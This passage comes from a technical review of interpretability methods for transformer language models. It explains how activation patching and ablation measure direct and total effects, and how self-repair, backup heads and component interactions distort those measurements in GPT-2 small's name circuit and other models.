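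The total effects of these two heads add up to 6.1, which is more than the whole logit difference. Both effects include the 3.0 that the S-inhibition head causes through the name mover, so total effects can't be read as shares of the logit difference.

The real model shows the same contrast. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the output of one head at a time with its value from a three-name prompt and let all later components respond. Over 1,000 pairs of prompts, the largest drops in the logit difference came from S-inhibition head 8.6 (1.21), induction head 5.5 (1.08), and S-inhibition heads 7.9 (0.99) and 8.10 (0.96). Replacing name movers 10.0 and 9.9 lowered it by only 0.38 and 0.29, and replacing 9.6 raised it by 0.47. The name movers' effects are low partly because other heads compensate when one is replaced. Ranked by direct effect,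 these three name movers are the most helpful heads in the model.

Patching only whole heads can miss the name movers, the heads that write the answer. Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", or added noise to it, and then restored single heads. With their detection rule, they found two or three of the four S-inhibition heads but never more than one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the full circuit takes both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

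The architecture partly explains why direct effects are concentrated in late layers. When all other heads are fixed, a change at an earlier position cannot reach the last position, so it cannot affect the output. Heads that write at "went" or at the second "John" therefore have a direct effect of exactly zero, whatever they compute. These include every circuit head in layers 0 to 6. In the last layer, a head's direct and total effects are equal because there are no later heads.

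The absence of large direct effects from the S-inhibition heads is an empirical finding about GPT-2 small. Heads in any layer could directly affect a name's score at the last position, but they can't favour the right name until information about the repetition has arrived there. In this model it arrives in layers 7 and 8, so the heads that directly favour the right name come later. Total effects appear earlier because they also include a head's effects through later heads. For the same model and prompts, a profile of total effects would point to layers 5 to 8 and a profile of direct effects to layers 9 to 11.

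The ranking by total effect also depends on the donor. Head 5.5 ranks second when the donor contains three different names. When the donor only swaps the two names, all four induction heads fall outside the top 26, according to Vaidvanathan and colleagues. This is probably because both prompts then contain a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition have similar outputs in both.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

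To test whether the 26 heads are enough to do the task, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside the circuit, left the MLPs intact, and measured how well the model still performed. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. The circuit includes each head only at certain token positions, so it contains 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

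A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F(M)$ is the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ is the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out components that the model uses. If either of two mechanisms is enough on its own, a circuit with only one of them will look perfect. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit, removing $K$ should affect the circuit and the full model equally, so that

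$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small. The gap was small when they removed random sets or whole groups, such as all the name movers. But when they searched for sets that made it as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what they had in common.

The minimality test checks for unnecessary heads. A head passes if removing it makes a noticeable difference once some set of other heads has been removed. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit scores 1.01 with head 8.10 and 0.24 without it. Removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, though the change was barely that large for two backup heads, from 0.45 to 0.41.

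A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit from 13 heads, leaving out the negative and backup heads and three less clear-cut ones. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but the more thorough search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

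The MLPs stayed active in all these tests. Removing a single MLP had a large effect only in the first layer, but removing all the MLPs above the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore account for how information about the names moves between positions, but the model also needs MLPs whose role Wang and colleagues did not work out.

### How the score depends on the ablation

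Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, with the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they used values from a single three-name prompt instead of averages, and when they ignored the token positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

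Vaidvanathan and colleagues made both changes that lower the score. In their test, ablating the heads outside the circuit reduced the logit difference by 1.44, about three times the gap Wang and colleagues reported.

Averaging can also hide failures, because the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before comparing the circuit with the model. When Miller and colleagues instead calculated the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the model's for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, the score was substantially higher. The percentages varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands, probably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero on those prompts.

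Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measures in which errors on different prompts can't cancel. They take the size of the error on each prompt, average it, and divide by the average effect of replacing the whole input:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average unexplained effect}}{\text{average total effect}}$$

They applied a version of this to induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. Their hypothesis was the simplest account of how such heads work, and it explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding routes, including ones that let the heads use several recent tokens, raised the figure to 73.5%.

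Some of the disagreement between ablations arises because they measure different things, not because one is wrong. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer built to calculate the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be included in the circuit, whereas resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. In the names task, mean ablation with averages over three-name prompts likewise preserves the information that a name should come next. The circuit of Wang and colleagues therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John", but not how it predicts that the next word is a name.

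### When the model chooses the name

The longest chain in the circuit has four attention steps, at "went", at the second "John" and then twice at "to". Each step uses the previous one's output, so the architecture requires it to happen in a later layer. The chain could end in any layer from 3 to 11, but GPT-2 small writes the name mainly in layers 9 and 10, at a relative depth of 0.75 to 0.83.

The information that determines the choice reaches the last position earlier, in layers 7 and 8, and doesn't have to include the answer. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had unrelated names and a reversed position. The model then preferred "John" by 1.96, although the donor sentences contained neither "John" nor "Mary". The name movers applied the donor's position information to the names in the original sentence, much as Pythia-2.8b applied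 a donor's question to the receiver's story in Variengien and Winsor's experiments.

As in those experiments, the effect of swapping the last position's whole state should depend on the donor. A donor that repeats "Mary", the name at the other position, would probably reverse the answer if swapped in just before layer 9. A donor with different names in the same arrangement would probably have little effect unless the swap came after the name movers had copied the name.

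If the chain works as described, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes, because the early heads would no longer single out one name. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the difference was 3.64, and the model preferred the wrong name on only 0.4% of prompts. This supports the claim that the answer depends on detecting a repeated name. It is weaker evidence for the role of the particular heads because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

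They looked only briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version. A small number of its heads also had strong direct effects on the output, but some of these attended to neither name, so the larger model may choose the name in a different way.

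## Components that compensate for a deleted one

The eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small matter little until someone removes the three regular ones. On the prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the right name's logit normally exceeded the other name's by 2.57. Removing all three regular name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, because the backup heads' direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.57 to 1.68. A researcher who looked only at the margin would conclude that the regular name movers supply about a tenth of it.

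To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backups at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, only about half the rise in the backups' direct contribution, so other components probably compensated for the frozen backups.

An experiment in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) suggests why the backups normally do less. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to copy the name. The backups can evidently do the same job, but something that the model adds between the two sets of heads suppresses them. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components work this way, each reducing whatever error remains in the provisional prediction, so that a later head makes the correction if an earlier one hasn't. As counterexamples,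 they informally observe that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have such replacements.

### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that whole layers can compensate for a deleted one in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured in two ways how much each attention and MLP layer affected the logit of the model's top token.

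To measure the direct effect, they multiplied the layer's output at the last position by the output matrix, with the final normalisation fixed at its usual scale. To measure the total effect, they replaced that output with its value from another prompt, let all later layers respond, and averaged over 15 replacement prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since an ablation also removes information from the input to later layers, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

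To find out why, they ablated one layer $k$ at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later component. If $D_l$ is the direct effect of component $l$ in the intact model and $D_l^{(k)}$ its direct effect after the ablation, the compensation is

$$C_k = \sum_{l \text{ after } k} \big(D_l^{(k)} - D_l\big)$$

If we ignore the final normalisation, ablating layer $k$ changes the logit by $-D_k + C_k$. If the layer directly adds 1.0 to the logit ($D_k = 1.0$) and later components make up 0.7 ($C_k = 0.7$), ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3.

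The later components responded in two ways. In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, such as ablating the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 raised the top token's logit more than before, while other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLPs normally lower that logit, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

The total effect alone can't distinguish these responses. Suppose a component adds $x$, and a later one adds $-x$ only when the first has added $x$. Removing the first doesn't change the output, because the later component was already cancelling its contribution. Now suppose the later component adds nothing while the first is working, and adds $x$ when the first is removed. Removing the first again doesn't change the output, but in this case its contribution had been reaching the output and the later component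 replaced it.

In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer's direct effect predicted the compensation best at layer 23 (relative depth 0.72), where it accounted for 92% of the variance. When that layer was ablated, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs erasing less. Attention contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier, so the image of new heads growing fits those layers better. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, produced GPT-2's backup heads. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout isn't required for self-repair.

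### A rescaled output and neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single attention heads on ordinary text. They resample-ablated each head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training data. They also tested several other models on smaller samples or with the same method. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

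Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of the direct effect hardly predicted how much ablating the head would change the logit.

Even some heads in the last layer of Pythia models showed self-repair. Attention and MLP work in parallel in these models, so no head or neuron can respond to a head in the last layer. Only the final normalisation comes after it. If $S$ is the scale by which this step divides the stream in the intact run, and $S'$ the scale after the ablation, then

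$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{head}$$

Removing a head that raises the correct token's logit often shortens the stream, because such a head tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream. $S'$ is then smaller than $S$, and dividing by it makes all the remaining contributions slightly larger. For example, suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which rescaling raises to 14.79. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change of scale has offset more than half of the loss.

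How often the scale shrinks depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation, counting only the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Zero-ablating another last-layer head could raise the correct token's logit even where that head's direct effect was positive.

Across many layers and models, the change in scale offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on these high-effect tokens. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, and setting negative values to 0 can raise the average. They also describe the figure as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. How much the change in scale affects a depth profile also depends on the measure. The scale multiplies all logits alike, so changing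 it offsets less of a loss in the logit difference when that difference is much smaller than the logit itself.

The other mechanism is a neuron-level version of the erasure described by McGrath and colleagues. Certain neurons in late MLPs lower the logit that an earlier head raises, and they lower it less when the head is deleted, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. The final MLP in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the single neuron that compensated most for head 30.8 offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

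Anti-erasure's overall share of the compensation would depend too much on the set-up to give a single figure. A few neurons can compensate more than the whole MLP does, because many of its other neurons change slightly in the opposite direction. The neurons that compensate also vary between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

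### How compensation bends an ablation curve

Only components that come after the ablated one can compensate. A head in layer 10 of a 32-layer model has more than twenty later layers that might respond, while a head in the last layer has at most one MLP and the final normalisation. Ablation can therefore understate the importance of a middle layer relative to a late one. In a hypothetical model where a middle layer and the last layer each add 1.0 to the answer's logit, if later layers restore 70% of the first loss and nothing restores the second, ablation would show effects of 0.3 and 1.0. The last layer would look more than three times as important, although both contribute equally.

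The bias that McGrath and colleagues measured in Chinchilla 7B is clearest in the middle and upper-middle layers, where researchers often look for the formation of a prediction. Ablating the earliest layers had large total effects but direct effects close to zero, because later layers build on what the earliest layers write. Measuring compensation against the direct effect is therefore not very informative there. Later layers might also rebuild the intermediate information that an early layer would have supplied, but McGrath and colleagues didn't test this. In the very late layers, the direct and total effects were close to each other, so the bias was small.

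Rushing and Nanda argue that partial compensation does limited harm when the aim is to list the components that matter. A few components have much larger effects than the rest, so they usually stand out even if ablation captures only part of their effect. Compensation distorts a depth profile more, because the profile's shape depends on the sizes of the effects. Measuring only direct effects avoids this problem, but it would make the S-inhibition heads in the name circuit seem nearly useless. Plotting direct and total effects side by side avoids having to choose between these errors.

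### Ablating with and without the primary set

A backup that does nothing in the intact model can look the same as an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove this by constructing two units with the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated alone, only one of which matters after another component is gone. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set $\mathcal{S}$. The score for candidate $u$ is

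$$\mathrm{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|\mathcal{S}}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in all the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta z_{u|\mathcal{S}}$ is the change from ablating it when $\mathcal{S}$ is already missing. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of either change as its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, and a backup head that has little effect until $\mathcal{S}$ is removed scores high.

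Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers of GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads. A documented backup ranked above a head that isn't one with probability 0.941, where guessing would give 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665, and the best that used only the model without its name movers reached 0.767. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for depth and the damage they caused, gave an average of 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and doesn't result from a general disturbance of the model. Fixing the final and intermediate normalisation scales raised the score to 0.983, so the method isn't detecting rescaling.

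The comparison favours methods of this type, because researchers identified the backups by how they changed when the name movers were removed. Measuring the growth in each head's direct effect on the two names does even better, at 0.971, but requires knowing the names. A second test doesn't use the list of documented backups. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs. The margin fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the documented backups and 0.27 when they froze random heads. The method seems to have found compensating heads that the original list lacks.

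Adding these eight heads to a circuit without backups also made it respond more like the full model when the name movers were removed. The gap between their responses fell from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the circuit with the documented backups. Choosing heads only by their effect after the removal narrowed the gap further, to 0.18. But ablating those heads disturbed predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as ablating the eight, so they probably include heads that matter for most text.

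The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In tests on four groups of heads, the score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. Adding the selected heads to an induction circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight other models, but better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

### The value an ablation inserts

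Every ablation replaces the value it removes with another, and Li and Janson showed that the replacement value can cause much of the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the replacement value also explains much of what looks like repair. They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

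If a core neuron has activation $a(x)$ on a prompt and $a(x')$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Inserting the value $v$ then gives the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. For the true statement, the doses are:

| Inserted value | Dose | Signal that later layers receive |
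|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | the normal one |
| 4 | 0 | neither true nor false |
| 2 | −1 | that of the false statement |
| 0 | −2 | twice as far towards false |

Setting this neuron to zero removes its information and also sends later layers an exaggerated signal that the statement is false. If the activations were 6 and 5 instead, zero would be a dose of −11, so the same ablation gives a different dose on every prompt. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference prompts are balanced, but the dose can be far from 0 on a particular pair. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which prompt supplies the value.

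Ahmad and colleagues then set the core to a series of doses and measured how much other units contributed to the right verdict at each one. For a later unit $r$, they replaced its activation with the one from the partner prompt, under the matching dose, and recorded the drop in the margin between "True" and "False" answers. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

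$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ describes how the unit responds to the core's signal. Units with a negative slope, called counterweights, oppose that signal, and units with a positive slope, called relays, pass it on. Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays, and 13 had no slope that passed the statistical test.

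One counterweight, a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma, lowered the correct margin by about 2.1 in the intact model, summed over true and false statements. When the core's signal was reversed (dose −1), it raised the margin by about 1.1. On the fitted lines, it still lowered the margin slightly when the core's signal was removed (dose 0), as did the main example in each of the other three models. These units supported the right verdict only when the core carried some of the opposite signal. An ablation that inserts such a signal can therefore make them look like backups, even though removing the core's information alone would only have weakened their opposition to the right verdict.

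If a unit stayed inactive until the core failed, its response curve would bend instead of following a straight line. To check for this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range. This supports a gradual response, although other smooth curves could fit too, and the response flattens beyond −1. Slopes also tended to be steeper for units whose input weights align with the core's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Alignment predicted a unit's effect in the intact model about as well, so the relationship isn't specific to compensation.

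The argument changes the explanation of self-repair more than its consequences for ablation, because later units still offset part of the loss. In Gemma, at a dose of −1, the neuron in layer 38 alone restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. In Llama, the main example changed the margin that survived on true statements by less than 2%.

A unit with a negative slope can still support the answer. GPT-2's backup heads had a positive direct contribution of 0.57 before the name movers were removed and 1.68 afterwards. If the removal counted as dose 0 and the intact model as dose 1, the slope would be −1.11, and the backups would contribute 1.68 on their own, which the name movers normally reduce. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test in the name circuit follow the line, all as counterweights. That fits a response already built into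 the intact model, but the backups still give the right name extra support after the removal.

Rescaling is also still a cause of repair after deletions. It explained at most 4.5% of the change in the units Ahmad and colleagues checked, but their experiments replaced the core's signal with the opposite one, which need not shorten the stream. They accept that deleting a component can shorten it, so their figure doesn't contradict the 30% found by Rushing and Nanda. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence also comes from one task and from units chosen because their output weights relate to words for truth or falsehood, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about models in general. It is still unclear how much of the response comes directly from each unit's changed input and how much passes through other components.

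### Opposition between neighbouring layers

In the intact model, adjacent layers also tend to oppose each other, not just selected neurons. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 in the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average.

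To test whether each layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution before it reached the next layer. Doubling the contribution increased the next layer's opposition to it, and reducing the contribution weakened the opposition, in a nearly linear relation. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often added something in the direction of the missing vector, especially in the early layers. As in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, the response to a deletion continued a relation already present in the intact model. In OLMo 7B, the opposition was absent 5% of the way through training and visible by 21%, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

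The opposition is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which could flatten an ablation curve there. Deleting one of these layers removes its contribution, but also the part of the next layer's output that would have cancelled some of it. How much this affects predictions is uncertain, because the cosine is computed over the whole vector and much of what a layer cancels may be irrelevant to the next token. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this opposition, so it can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

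### Recovery from damaged prompts

Models can also recover when the damage is in the prompt. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) treat this as a separate problem from self-repair because every component still works. They replaced, deleted or misspelled parts of prompts, then patched in states from the undamaged versions to see where patching affected the correct token's logit. In a 10-layer attention-only model trained on number sequences, patching a damaged position in the first layer had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. By layers 3 to 4, patching undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from patching the last position. In pretrained models, including Qwen3-32B, the effect shifted between positions in the same order.

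The architecture forces much of this order, as it does for other handoffs, so the depth at which the effect moves is the informative result. That depth varied between tasks. Garg and Beck also ablated up to all eight attention heads in one layer of the small model, and accuracy stayed close to normal on average. They conclude that recovery doesn't depend on the heads of any single layer, though a layer that matters could go unnoticed in an average over layers.

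## Why patching and ablation can disagree about the same component

When patching a component flips the answer but ablating it doesn't, the cause may be self-repair, or it may be that the two experiments make different changes. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation can disagree even when no other component responds to either.

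### When contributions simply add

The proof uses a simplified model in which the state that determines the prediction is a sum:

$$F(x) = F_0(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,v_i$$

Each component $i$ adds a fixed direction $v_i$ to the state, scaled by an amount $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$, and $F_0$ is the rest of the state. A linear function maps the state to a margin between two answers, such as a logit difference, whose sign determines which answer scores higher. If one unit of $v_i$ changes the margin by $\beta_i$, component $i$ contributes $\beta_i\alpha_i(x)$ to the margin.

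Let $x_A$ be the donor prompt and $x_B$ the receiver. The two interventions change the receiver's margin by

$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\big[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

Only the patching formula includes the donor's value. If a component contributes nothing in the receiver and a lot in the donor, patching it has a large effect and ablating it has none. If it contributes the same amount in both, patching has no effect, but ablation can have a large one. The size of one effect therefore doesn't limit the size of the other.

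Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 to the margin in the receiver and +1 in the donor, and nothing else contributes. The receiver's margin is then −1 and the donor's is +2.

- Patching one component replaces −0.5 with +1. The margin becomes +0.5, so the answer flips.
- Deleting one component removes −0.5. The margin becomes −0.5, so the answer stays the same.

The other component contributes −0.5 in every case, so there is no repair. We would conclude from patching alone that either component can decide the answer, and from ablation alone that the model can do without either one. The patch flips the answer because it adds support for the donor's answer as well as removing support for the receiver's.

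Replacing $\alpha_i(x_B)$ with any value $r$, as other kinds of ablation do, changes the margin by $\beta_i[r - \alpha_i(x_B)]$. In the example, the average contribution over the two prompts is +0.25, so mean ablation of one component gives a margin of −0.25, between the results of deletion and patching.

### Where normalisation breaks the model

The formulas hold only if contributions add up, the margin is a linear function of the state, and deleting one component leaves all others unchanged. The final normalisation breaks linearity, but this is fairly harmless because in models such as Llama it rescales all logits alike and can't change the margin's sign.

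Normalisation inside a layer causes more trouble. The MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it, so deleting an attention head also changes the MLP's output. If $r_1$ is the stream after attention, $\eta$ is the deleted part of the head's output, and $g$ is the normalisation followed by the MLP, the additive model leaves out

$$\Delta(x) = g\big(r_1(x) - \eta(x)\big) - g\big(r_1(x)\big)$$

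For small deletions, this term is roughly proportional to $\eta$. If the experimenter deletes only the MLP, $\eta = 0$, so the term is zero. Khemais derives this for a layer that feeds the output directly. In a lower layer, later layers can respond to a deleted MLP too.

Khemais tested these ideas on four-layer transformers. Each prompt lists three pairs of symbols, followed by one of two markers and one more symbol. After one marker, the network has to return the last symbol's partner. After the other, it has to convert the last symbol by a fixed rule, then return the partner of the result.

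In one network, patching the first layer's MLP output flipped 85% of answers, with a median recovery of 1.04 times the gap between the two runs. With that MLP ablated, the network still answered 57% of the receiver-type prompts correctly. Khemais presents this as the disagreement expected from the formulas, and links the recovery above 1 to redundancy between components. But in the worked example, each redundant component recovers only half the gap. In the additive model, a patch can recover more than the whole gap only if the rest of the model's contribution to the gap has the opposite sign. Three later layers could have responded to the ablation, so the experiment doesn't rule out self-repair.

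Ablating an additional component can cause the opposite error instead of making the first one worse. In another network, deleting one head made it convert the symbol when it shouldn't have, on 93% of prompts. When Khemais also deleted the MLP in the same layer, the network instead failed to convert the symbol when it should have, on 97.7% of prompts.

The size of the omitted interaction does not reliably show when the additive model can be trusted. In the first 14 combinations of networks and deleted components, the interaction was below 6.8 logits wherever the additive model predicted the network's answers well, and above 9.9 wherever it didn't. Khemais then applied the same rule to all 39 possible combinations, 25 of them new. Nine broke the rule, and seven fell between 6.8 and 9.9 logits, where there had been none before. Three of the original 14 also switched groups when measured on new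 prompts.

Khemais withdrew the threshold but kept the weaker claim that the additive model's predictions get worse as the interaction grows (rank correlation −0.83). The correlation was −0.90 on a second task with a smaller network, but there were enough combinations to measure it only with a lower threshold for counting a component as relevant. All these networks were tiny and trained on artificial tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how well the additive model would describe a large language model.

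### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

Interactions also affect patching. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that restoring a component in a corrupted run and damaging it in a clean run measure different quantities, because the state of the rest of the model differs between the two runs.

Take two components with outputs $m$ and $r$ in the clean run and $m'$ and $r'$ in the corrupted run, and let $Y$ be the logit difference that results from a given pair of outputs. The two ways of patching the first component measure

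$$\text{restoring} = Y(m, r') - Y(m', r') \qquad\qquad \text{damaging} = Y(m, r) - Y(m', r)$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction:

$$INT = Y(m, r) - Y(m', r) - Y(m, r') + Y(m', r')$$

The damaging effect is therefore the restoring effect plus the interaction. To see where the interaction comes from, suppose that $Y = pm + qr + c\,mr$. Then restoring gives $(m - m')(p + cr')$, damaging gives $(m - m')(p + cr)$, and the difference is

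$$INT = c\,(m - m')(r - r')$$

This difference is zero if either component has the same output in both runs, or if $c = 0$, so that the two components' effects add. In a real transformer, $r$ stands for everything that reaches later layers without passing through the patched component, including the residual stream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a similar formula for that case, with the average curvature of the later computation in place of $c$.

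The two toy cases from Heimersheim and Nanda are extreme examples. If both components output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the interaction is +1 when the answer needs both ($Y = mr$) and −1 when either is enough ($Y = m + r - mr$).

In Khemais's additive model, $c$ is zero, so restoring and damaging always agree. The gap between patching and ablation in this model comes entirely from the inserted value. Interactions can also make two experiments disagree, even when both use the same pair of prompts.

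Interactions matter less when the two prompts are similar, because $m - m'$ and $r - r'$ are then small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by patching effect and by ablation effect. The rank correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the names task, it was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names. For unrelated names, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

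Tests on artificial models can miss the problem. Tracr compiles simple programs into transformer weights, so researchers know in advance how the resulting models work. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such models, because Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream. A method that identifies the right components on Tracr models may still fail on a trained model.

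### What each direction misses in the names circuit

The names circuit in GPT-2 small shows how large the difference can be for a single head. These are average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of prompts, where the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names:

| Head | Role | Restoring | Damaging | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
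| 5.5 | induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

Head 9.9 has the largest restoring effect in the model because its clean output contains the name "Mary", which raises the right answer's score even in a corrupted run. Damaging the head in the clean run has about a ninth of that effect. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers also rank lower when damaged. They rank between 4th and 12th by the effect of restoring them, but between 15th and 128th by the effect of damaging them.

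Restoring heads misses most of the earlier part of the circuit instead. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26 when damaged, but only head 5.5 does when restored, in 19th place. These heads help the name movers find the right name, but the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for the name movers to copy.

The two directions therefore have their largest effects at different depths, even though the model, task and prompt pairs are the same. The four largest restoring effects are all in layers 9 and 10, while the four largest damaging effects are in layers 5, 7 and 8.

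The interaction in the table measures how a head depends on the rest of the model as a whole. It can't show which other heads are responsible, so a negative interaction is not a reliable sign that a head is a backup for the name movers. For three of the four backup heads just mentioned, damaging all the name movers changed the head's own effect by at most 0.02. Head 10.2 has a small interaction of −0.07, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were damaged.

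Groups of heads also interact. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads, which raise the logit difference in favor of the right name when the circuit is intact, lower it once the circuit's outputs are replaced.

### Patching along a single direction

Researchers often suspect that a model represents a feature as one direction in a component's activation, and patch only that direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the donor's and receiver's activations, the patched activation is

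$$a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

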